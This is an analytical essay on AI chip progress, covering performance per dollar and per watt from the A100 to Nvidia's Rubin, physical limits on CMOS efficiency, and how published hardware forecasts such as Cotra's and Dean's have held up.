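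Fu's point about older chips assumes that newer ones are better, but it covers only improvements that have already happened. He and Dettmers also disagree about when a gain counts. Dettmers treats the gain from 4-bit arithmetic as used up because chips already have it, while Fu treated it as still to come because few models had been trained with it. When they debated in person on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu utilisation. Fu's argument weakens Dettmers's conclusion about AI progress, but testing the claim about hardware requires figures for the chips themselves.

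### What a dollar buys

In Epoch AI's data, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval of 36% to 66%), and almost all of that growth came after mid-2024. Epoch divides the combined peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

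Product cycles partly explain this uneven path. A chip doesn't get faster once it is on sale, so the average rises mainly when buyers switch to a new one. In the second quarter of 2024, the H100 and the closely related H200 accounted for 70% of spending. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 79%. Export rules also held the average down for a while. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, accounted for a tenth of spending in late 2024 and gave only a little over a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

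Epoch measures chip performance by multiplying dense peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to $15.8 \times 10^{15}$ bit-operations per second.

A shorter format can still raise the score if it more than doubles the speed. The next table gives each chip's score by format, using the dense rates Nvidia gives for Blackwell and for Rubin, the generation now replacing it.

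| Chip | 16-bit score | 8-bit score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15.8 | 15.8 | – |
| GB200 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| GB300 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Rubin | 64 | 140 | 140 |

(Scores are in $10^{15}$ bit-operations per second.)

The GB300's 8-bit rate is no higher than the GB200's, but its 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. Epoch doesn't state which format it used for each chip, but the format can be inferred from its prices. By Epoch's figures, the GB300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at 26,000 dollars. A score of 60 then implies a price of about 42,000 dollars, while a score of 40 implies 28,000, a quarter less than the price of the older GB200. The lower price is implausible, so Epoch almost certainly used the 4-bit rate for the GB300's score.

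If the GB300 is scored at 8 bits instead and the other figures in Epoch's quarterly data stay the same, growth falls from 49% to about 40% a year. The GB300 becomes 12% worse value than the GB200, and its advantage per dollar over Nvidia's 2016 P100 shrinks from Epoch's figure of 37-fold to about 25-fold. The 4-bit circuits are an improvement only for developers who use 4-bit numbers.

Performance per dollar also depends on the vendor's profit margin. By Epoch's figures, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the same chip's performance per dollar rose 25%. Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. This difference in pricing doesn't explain the trend, because for Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200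 and GB300 alone, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, slightly more than for the whole market.

Over a longer period, Dettmers has some support, because performance per dollar has improved more slowly since about 2020. Epoch's figures imply that the A100 of 2020 gave about ten times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, largely thanks to tensor cores. The GB200, which arrived more than four years after the A100, improved on it by a factor of only about 2.6. Peak performance rose eightfold over that second period, but the price of a chip roughly tripled, which accounts for much of the slowdown.

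Dettmers concludes more broadly that better chips no longer offset the rising cost of larger models, as they once did. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending must grow about 1.7-fold to account for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending now accounts for more than half of the growth, but better hardware still contributes a large share.

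### From the A100 to Rubin

Chip specifications show how much each generation gained from better circuits and how much from more silicon and power. The power figures for the A100 and H100 come from the *H100 white paper*. Nvidia's specification page for Rubin doesn't list maximum power, so the range below comes from AgentWiki, a less reliable source. Rubin's transistor count is from Wccftech.

| | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
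|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit peak (trillion operations/s) | 624 (integers) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| Large dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |

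A die is a single piece of silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, according to Spheron. That is close to the largest area a printing machine can expose at once. To go beyond that, Nvidia joins two such dies in one package. The gains below are calculated on the assumption that this doubles the area, without counting two smaller pieces of silicon in Rubin that handle input and output.

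| Step | Number format | Total gain | Per unit of area | Per watt | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 16-bit | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| H100 to GB200 | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GB200 to Rubin | 16-bit | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8–1.1 | price unknown |
| GB200 to Rubin | 8-bit | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.8–2.3 | price unknown |

All of the H100's gain over the A100 came from better use of the same chip area. The H100 had 22% more tensor cores, each of which did twice as much per cycle, and its clock was about 30% faster, for a combined gain of 3.2 times. Nvidia's advertised sixfold gain compared 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100, and half of it disappears when both chips use the same format. Higher power accounts for about half of the 3.2-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The H100 cost 2.5 times as much as the A100, so buyers got only 1.3 times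 as much performance per dollar.

With the GB200, three-quarters of the gain came from the second die. SemiAnalysis likewise puts the rise in 16-bit speed at 153%, and notes that memory bandwidth grew less. Nvidia made the GB200's chip and its predecessor with versions of the same manufacturing process, so better transistors contributed little. Yet this step brought buyers more per dollar than the previous one. Manufacturing a die costs a few hundred dollars, a small part of the selling price, so Nvidia could double the silicon and charge only about 1.4 times as much.

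Most of this gain shows up in real training. Nvidia reports that 512 Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, took 269 minutes to complete a standard training test on Llama 3.1 405B, while 512 Blackwell chips took 121. That makes Blackwell 2.2 times as fast, compared with 2.5 times on paper. At 1.4 times the price, it delivers about 1.5 times as much training per dollar. In a separate comparison, Nvidia claims that Blackwell is three times as fast and delivers nearly twice as much training per dollar.

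Rubin's gain over the GB200 depends heavily on the number format. Its advertised 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second is five times the GB200's, but Tom's Hardware points out that this figure is for sparse calculations. The dense rate is 35,000 trillion, or 3.5 times the GB200's. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast.

At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 does about 5,800 operations per second per transistor, the H100 12,400, the GB200 12,000 and Rubin 11,900. This figure has not improved since the H100 came out in 2022, so all the extra 16-bit speed since then has come from adding transistors. But in 8-bit arithmetic, the figure rose from about 24,000 for the GB200 to 52,000 for Rubin.

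Nvidia has evidently devoted much of its new chip, Rubin, to arithmetic on short numbers. Rubin does 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, whereas earlier chips did twice as many. A ratio of 4.4 is plausible, since a 16-bit floating-point multiplier combines over seven times as many pairs of bits as an 8-bit one. But this shift can't go on for long, because Nvidia can reassign only the circuits still used for 16-bit arithmetic.

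Rubin is also the first new generation since Dettmers declared that the last significant one had arrived. Its 16-bit performance fits his forecast fairly well, but its 8-bit performance contradicts it. Speed in that format rose 3.5-fold on about the same area of silicon, even though the format was already four years old. Compared with a GB200 at about $37,000, Rubin gives more 16-bit performance per dollar only if it costs less than $60,000, and more 8-bit performance per dollar if it costs less than about $130,000.

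### What a watt buys

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles about every two years. Meta's MTIA was the most efficient chip then available for 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, ahead of the H100. Blackwell's power draw was still unknown. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year, which can be checked against the specifications of newer chips.

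| Chip | 16-bit operations per joule (trillions) | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.8 | 1.6 | – |
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
| GB200 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| GB300 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15.2–19.4 |

If efficiency had kept improving by 40% a year, it would have risen 3.8-fold in the four years between the H100 and Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic it rose only 1.2- to 1.6-fold, and the GB200 only matched what Meta's chip had already reached. In 8-bit arithmetic it rose 2.7- to 3.4-fold, or 28–36% a year. The trend has therefore slowed sharply for developers who stay with 16-bit arithmetic, but only a little for those who use 8-bit.

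The 16-bit figures may be too pessimistic. A chip's maximum power is set for its most demanding work, and Rubin may draw less when it does 16-bit arithmetic. The maximum also includes power for memory and links, which have become faster. Rubin's move to a 3 nm process alone should have cut the energy per operation by about a third, so some of the extra power must be going to something other than 16-bit arithmetic.

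Chips also use only part of a data centre's electricity, about 40% according to Epoch AI. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the site's other equipment. If the chips ran at the maximum power that AgentWiki gives, that would leave 200 to 700 watts per chip for cooling, networks and ordinary processors. Nvidia therefore probably expects the chips to run below maximum power. Developers with a fixed power supply would then get less than peak performance from each chip.

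### Memory and racks

HBM has brought repeated gains rather than a single one. Memory bandwidth rose 1.7-fold from the A100 to the H100, 2.4-fold to the GB200 and another 2.4-fold to Rubin. Dettmers accepts that HBM will keep getting faster but treats this as a minor exception. Yet he also says that data movement is what holds chips back, so faster memory addresses the main limit. It lets a chip use more of its existing arithmetic capacity, a gain that peak figures don't show.

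Some workloads have gained much more than those figures suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* measured 12 times as much performance per dollar from a B300, a close relative of the GB300, as from an H100. The test ran a large language model on long tasks, with 4-bit numbers on the newer chip and 8-bit numbers on the older one. The chips' peak rates and Epoch's prices would explain about a 4.6-fold gain. Much of the rest probably comes from memory, since the newer chip has 3.6 times as much and reads it 2.4 times as fast. But the test measured inference, which depends on memory far more than training does.

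Dettmers's date for the end of rack-level gains is too recent to judge, and Rubin's design offers mixed evidence. Its standard rack links 72 chips, the same number as the GB200's, so the number of chips in a group has stopped growing for now. Each chip's links are 1.7 times as fast as before, slightly more than the 1.6-fold rise in 16-bit arithmetic speed but far less than the 3.5-fold rise in 8-bit speed. Developers who use the shorter number formats will therefore find it harder to keep the chips busy.

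## Projecting the efficiency of AI training hardware

Chips of the kind in use today can probably become about 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 before they reach a physical limit. At the recent trend of 40% a year, that would take about 16 years. Growth will probably be slower, because some of the sources of improvement are running out. How much slower depends largely on whether engineers find new ones.

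### The energy ceiling

The 200-fold figure comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, in which Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that a CMOS chip could do. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the type of transistor circuit in practically all processors. The estimate considers the three main ways a chip turns energy into heat: switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current.

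For switching, they started from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Random thermal motion would constantly flip a bit held with so little energy, so a reliable circuit needs 10 to 100 times as much. The number of switches per operation also matters. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch at a time, so the minimum is about 30. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000.

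Each switch also charges at least one wire. With capacitance $C_L$ per metre, length $L$ and voltage $V$, and with $N$ switches that each use energy $Q$, the energy per operation is

$$E = N\,(Q + C_L L V^2)$$

The table gives the ranges that Ho and colleagues used. The middle value is the geometric mean of the two ends.

| Quantity | Chips around 2023 | Range at the limit | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
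| Energy per switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ or more per gate | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per operation | – | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per metre) | 200 | 20 to 200 | 63 |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

At the middle values of the ranges, switching and wires each use about $5 \times 10^{-17}$ joules per operation, which allows $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times, and the geometric mean of the results was $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. The mean is lower than the middle-value estimate because in most draws either switching or wiring uses much more energy than the other and accounts for most of the total.

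The final model leaves out leakage. An older estimate of leakage per transistor would imply 520 watts for an H100, most of its 700-watt limit, but modern fin-shaped transistors leak so little that the figure is nearer a hundredth of a watt. Leakage could matter again at very low voltages. One cited study found that a multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that leakage adds more energy use than the lower voltage saves. Circuits also switch much more slowly at such voltages, so a developer would need more chips to do the same work.

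Ho and colleagues divided the ceiling by 16, following the square law for multipliers, to compare it with the H100's 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. The result is $2.9 \times 10^{14}$ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which puts the possible gain between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

The 207-fold gain requires much larger improvements than the industry has planned. The official 2022 roadmap, which runs to 2037, projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts, a gate pitch that falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres, and no reduction in wire capacitance. On those assumptions, the energy to charge one wire falls by a factor of only 1.7. Even if each operation needed only 300 switches, the wires alone would limit chips to about 11 times the H100's efficiency.

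### The effect of 4-bit numbers

The 207-fold gain compares 16-bit operations with 16-bit operations, so the move to 4-bit arithmetic has not used up any of it. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling by the H100's 16-bit efficiency gives a gain of over 3,300-fold, but a factor of 16 comes from the change of format. The next table gives the remaining headroom for each format, based on the chips' peak rates and maximum power.

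| Chip | 16-bit headroom | 4-bit headroom |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 207× | – |
| GB200 | 140× | 570× |
| GB300 | 160× | 440× |
| Rubin | 130–170× | 240–310× |

There is more room for improvement at 4-bit precision because real chips gain less from lower precision than the square law predicts. Some of that improvement may be unachievable, since the model includes only a multiplier, and training has to add up the products at higher precision.

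### What the ceiling leaves out

The model covers the short wires inside arithmetic units but ignores traffic to external memory, which would dominate the energy use of a chip near the ceiling. At the ceiling, a 16-bit operation would use 0.0034 picojoules. Reading one bit from external memory uses about 5 picojoules, according to Ho and colleagues. If a chip multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and moves each number only once, it does 2,731 operations per byte, so memory adds 0.015 picojoules to each operation, more than four times the energy of the arithmetic. Unless memory also improved, the chip would be about 39 times as efficient as an H100 instead of 207 times.

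The ceiling could also be too low, because it excludes several technologies that might do better than conventional CMOS, including analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory. The most radical excluded technology is reversible logic, which would recover most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. It would erase almost no information, so Landauer's principle would hardly limit it. Engineers would have to redesign their circuits substantially, and Ho and colleagues didn't assess whether that is feasible.

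Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how efficient irreversible computing could become if it reached Landauer's limit. At that limit, a joule can erase about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits. If an 8-bit operation erases ten bits, the maximum is $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule, about three million times the $10^{13}$ that Forethought gives for current chips. Rubin comes close to $10^{13}$ in 8-bit arithmetic. Forethought expects conventional chips to improve about a hundredfold, but it bases this on Epoch's estimate of roughly 200-fold, so the two estimates aren't independent.

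The brain's efficiency is some evidence that much better hardware is possible. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as digital AI hardware in sustained use. The range is wide partly because neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so any conversion is uncertain. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for building AI accelerators from devices beyond digital CMOS, but it describes a research programme rather than a working chip.

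### From a ceiling to a date

If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the estimated ceiling of a 200-fold gain over the H100, or 7.6 doublings, about 16 years after its release, around 2038. Because growth is exponential, even a large change in the estimated ceiling would move this date by only a few years. A 40-fold limit would take 11 years to reach, and a 1,000-fold limit would take 21.

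The growth rate is also uncertain. According to figures that Ho and colleagues cite, computers doubled their operations per joule every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. At the later rate, 7.6 doublings take 21 years.

All these dates are based on efficiency growing at full speed until it hits the ceiling. If growth instead starts at 40% a year and falls in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale, efficiency rises 12-fold in ten years and 29-fold in 16, and never quite reaches the ceiling. The ceiling therefore gives the earliest plausible date for progress to end, but is little help in predicting how efficiency will grow until then.

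### Published forecasts

Forecasters have mostly either extended a trend or worked back from a physical limit. Ajeya Cotra did both in her 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the world. She assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years (32% growth a year) and level off after a millionfold gain.

She also broke down a possible 144-fold gain over about 20 years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3, chip designs suited to deep learning a factor of 6, and cheaper chips the remaining factor of 8. Chips would become cheaper because, once designs change more slowly, companies can spread research costs over more units, accept lower prices and benefit from economies of scale. In this forecast, cheaper chips partly offset the slower technical progress.

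Cotra's growth rate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* found the same 2.5-year doubling time for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, though performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning. Performance per dollar grew about 25% a year from the A100 to the GB200 and 49% a year across the market from 2023 to 2025. Her 32% falls between these rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, also judges that she was close on hardware prices and spending. Her large error was in software. She expected the efficiency of algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%.

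The millionfold limit is harder to defend for conventional chips. If chips were free and electricity prices stayed constant, computation would still cost about a tenth of what it does on an H100. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would bring the total improvement to about 2,200-fold, and switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could raise it to 35,000-fold. Further gains would require cheaper electricity or a successor to CMOS.

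Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) projects the speed of graphics chips under explicit physical limits. It fits the 32-bit speed of 1,948 chips to transistor size and the number of cores, which together explain almost all the progress. It then assumes that transistors can't shrink below a limit somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, and that each core will always need at least roughly as many transistors as the leanest designs have used. The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035 at $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

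It is too early to test those dates, but the model already has three weaknesses. First, it leaves out tensor cores, so it doesn't describe the arithmetic that AI training uses. The H100's 32-bit rate, $0.67 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s, is below the predicted plateau, while its 16-bit tensor cores reach the top of the range. Second, the model uses process names to measure transistor size. TSMC's process names should reach 1.4 nanometres in 2028, about on schedule, but the gate pitch has hardly changed. Third, the model leaves out stacked chips, which could add transistors without shrinking them.

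*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) makes a shorter-range projection for *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. It combines Epoch's older trend of 35% annual growth in performance per unit of chip area with expected growth of 65% a year in chip production. The projection can now be tested against Rubin.

| | Dean's forecast | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to an H100 | 6× | 4× | 8.8× |
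| Speed per unit of area | 2.5× | 2× | 4.4× |
| Site power per H100-equivalent (watts) | 700 in 2026, 550 in 2027 | 620 | 280 |

(The power figures for Rubin assume Nvidia's 2,500 watts of site power per chip. Dean's are averages for all AI chips.)

Dean's forecast was too high for 16-bit arithmetic and too low for 8-bit. Dean expected the move to a 3 nm process to add 70% to performance, which is close to the gain TSMC claims for pure logic but far above the 30% it claims for a whole chip. Dean also didn't anticipate how much of Rubin Nvidia would devote to low-precision arithmetic. The forecast of total supply has been more accurate so far. Dean's estimates of computing power produced grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI measures.

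More recent work adds few independent projections. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends to 2031 but relies heavily on Dean's forecast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses a round figure of $10^{12}$ operations per joule for 2026 and warns that Rubin may not beat Blackwell per joule because it draws so much more power. TSMC's roadmap is the most specific guide for manufacturing, and it implies that work per joule will double between 2023 and 2028, or grow by 15% a year.

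### A projection by parts

Splitting the trend into sources shows what happens when one of them runs out. Suppose that manufacturing improves efficiency by 20% a year and design by 17%. Together they give

$$1.20 \times 1.17 = 1.40$$

or the 40% trend. If both continue for ten years, efficiency rises 29-fold. Now suppose that design can improve by only another factor of 2 in total. At 17% a year, it takes

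$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.17} = 4.4 \text{ years}$$

to use that up. Manufacturing continues at 20% a year, so the ten-year gain is $1.20^{10} \times 2$, or about 12-fold. For the first four years, the total grows exactly as before, and nobody looking only at the total could detect the coming slowdown. Then growth halves to 20% a year, and the doubling time rises from 2.1 to 3.8 years.

| Assumptions for the next ten years | Total gain |
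|---|---|
| Both parts continue | 29× |
| Design has a factor of 2 left, and a new source adds another factor of 2 | 25× |
| Design has a factor of 2 left | 12× |
| The same, with manufacturing at 15% a year | 8× |
| Design has nothing left | 6× |

The 15% in the fourth row comes from TSMC's roadmap, so the 20% in the other rows is probably generous. The factor of 2 for design is a guess, but a reasonable one given the earlier cases. Removing the rest of the instruction overhead would make arithmetic about 1.2 times as efficient, and perfect placement would add at most about another factor of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.4. Moving more circuits from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could raise the total, but only for developers who can train with 4-bit numbers.

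The split itself is also uncertain. The projection treats the two sources as independent, although most design gains need extra transistors from manufacturing.

### Extending trends and listing sources

A forecaster who extrapolates only the overall trend can miss that the sources of improvement are running out. Clock rates rose by about 40% a year until the early 2000s. At that rate, they would have gone from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to about 3,200 GHz by 2024, but the actual figure was 6.2 GHz. The pipeline studies of 2002, which measured how much room for improvement remained, provided a better warning.

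A forecast based only on known sources of improvement can be too low because it leaves out new ones. A forecaster in 2012 who counted only on more and faster transistors would have predicted that Nvidia's chips would become about 28 times as fast by 2022. Their peak training speed rose about 250-fold, mainly because Nvidia introduced 16-bit arithmetic and matrix units. The dark-silicon forecast of 2011 left out the same kinds of change. Chau's *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning* takes a similar approach to the whole field, arguing that the methods behind recent progress have largely stagnated or will probably do so within ten years. Even if he is right about all of them, progress could continue through other methods.

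A list of known sources of improvement will nearly always look too short, because engineers can't describe an invention before they have made it. But adding an allowance for new inventions based only on past ones assumes that they will keep arriving at the same rate, as with the stacked S-curves. The best a forecaster can do is state the allowance openly. In the table above, one new source worth a factor of 2 would close most of the gap between 12-fold and 29-fold, so the forecast depends more on the allowance than on the exact growth rate of manufacturing.

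In *Frontiers of compute*, McKinsey assessed 13 technologies that could lower the cost of running AI models, including advanced packaging, new memory systems and optical links, and concluded that no single one was likely to be enough. That study concerns inference, and having many candidates doesn't show that any of them will deliver a large gain in training.

### What slower hardware would mean for training

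Better hardware accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in training computation. The computation used for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI, which leaves a factor of 1.43 for computation per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, that is

$$\frac{\ln 1.43}{\ln 5} = 22\%$$

of the total. With the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures for chip prices, the share is 25%.

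If growth in performance per dollar fell from 49% to 20% a year while spending kept growing as before, the computation used in the largest training run would grow about fourfold a year instead of fivefold. After five years, the largest run would use about a third as much computation as on the old trend, but still about a thousand times as much as at the start.

Hardware matters much more once spending slows. The table shows how long the computation in the largest training run would take to grow a hundredfold.

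| Growth in spending per year | Hardware improves 49% a year | Hardware improves 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| None | 12 years | 25 years |

At today's growth in spending, slower hardware costs less than half a year. With constant spending, it costs 14 years.

Spending is likely to slow at some point, because the largest training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of that supply doubles annually. Starting from 1% of a year's new capacity, the largest run would need all of it in less than seven years. Dean expected the leading AI company's total computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, more slowly than today's training runs.

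Electricity sets a similar limit. If runs don't get longer and efficiency improves by 40% a year, fivefold annual growth in computation means that each year's run needs 3.6 times as much power as the previous year's. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of data centres across the United States could supply 2 to 45 gigawatts for one training run. If a run used one gigawatt, a run three years later would need about 45. If efficiency improved by only 20% a year, runs would need that much power about four months sooner.

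Even chips at the efficiency ceiling couldn't sustain fivefold annual growth in training compute for long. Ho and colleagues calculated that a year-long run using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021 could do about $10^{35}$ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the amount used to train GPT-4. At that growth rate, training runs would reach this size 14 years after GPT-4, around 2037. Developers will run into limits on money, chips or electricity well before then, and most growth after that will come from better hardware.

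Chip prices could keep falling for a while even if efficiency stalls. An H100 sells for far more than its silicon costs to make, so more competition could lower prices, as Cotra expected.

### Could AI research speed up chip progress?

AI systems that do the work of chip engineers could increase research effort far faster than companies can hire people. Forethought describes this as a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which run better AI. It treats this loop separately from the loops in which AI improves software or builds more chips.

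The formula that Bloom and colleagues used for Moore's law can help estimate the possible effect of diminishing returns. We assume that its exponent of 0.2 for transistor density also applies to energy efficiency, that efficiency initially grows 40% a year, and that chips can still improve 200-fold.

| Research effort | Years to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|
| Constant | 28 |
| Ten times as high | 2.8 |
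| Ten times as high, with some duplicated work | 5 |
| Ten times as fast in research, but half the time goes to manufacturing and tests | 15 |

The third row raises effort to the power of 0.75, as Bloom and colleagues did to allow for duplicated work. The last row applies Amdahl's law. If half of the time needed for each advance goes to building equipment, making test wafers and measuring them, making the research ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. The actual share of time these steps take is unknown, but wafers take months to pass through a factory no matter how quickly an AI system designs the circuits on them. Better simulation could reduce that share by replacing some physical tests.

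Dean expected AI to have a small effect on hardware efficiency, even in a scenario where it automates most research in 2027. Automated chip design raised the projected performance per unit of area in that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9%, mostly through chips specialised for inference. Dean reasoned that further improvements keep getting harder and that AI companies would use most of their automated research on other problems. The forecast also covered less time than it takes to develop a new manufacturing process, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect in the 2030s.

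The gain in every row of the table ends at the same 200-fold limit. More research can get us to that limit sooner, and could show that the true figure is 40 or 1,000, but it can't change the energy that physics requires to erase a bit at a given temperature. To go further, human or AI researchers would have to replace conventional CMOS with something else, such as reversible logic. AI might speed up that replacement, but until someone builds a working and affordable version, a forecast can include it only as a possibility.
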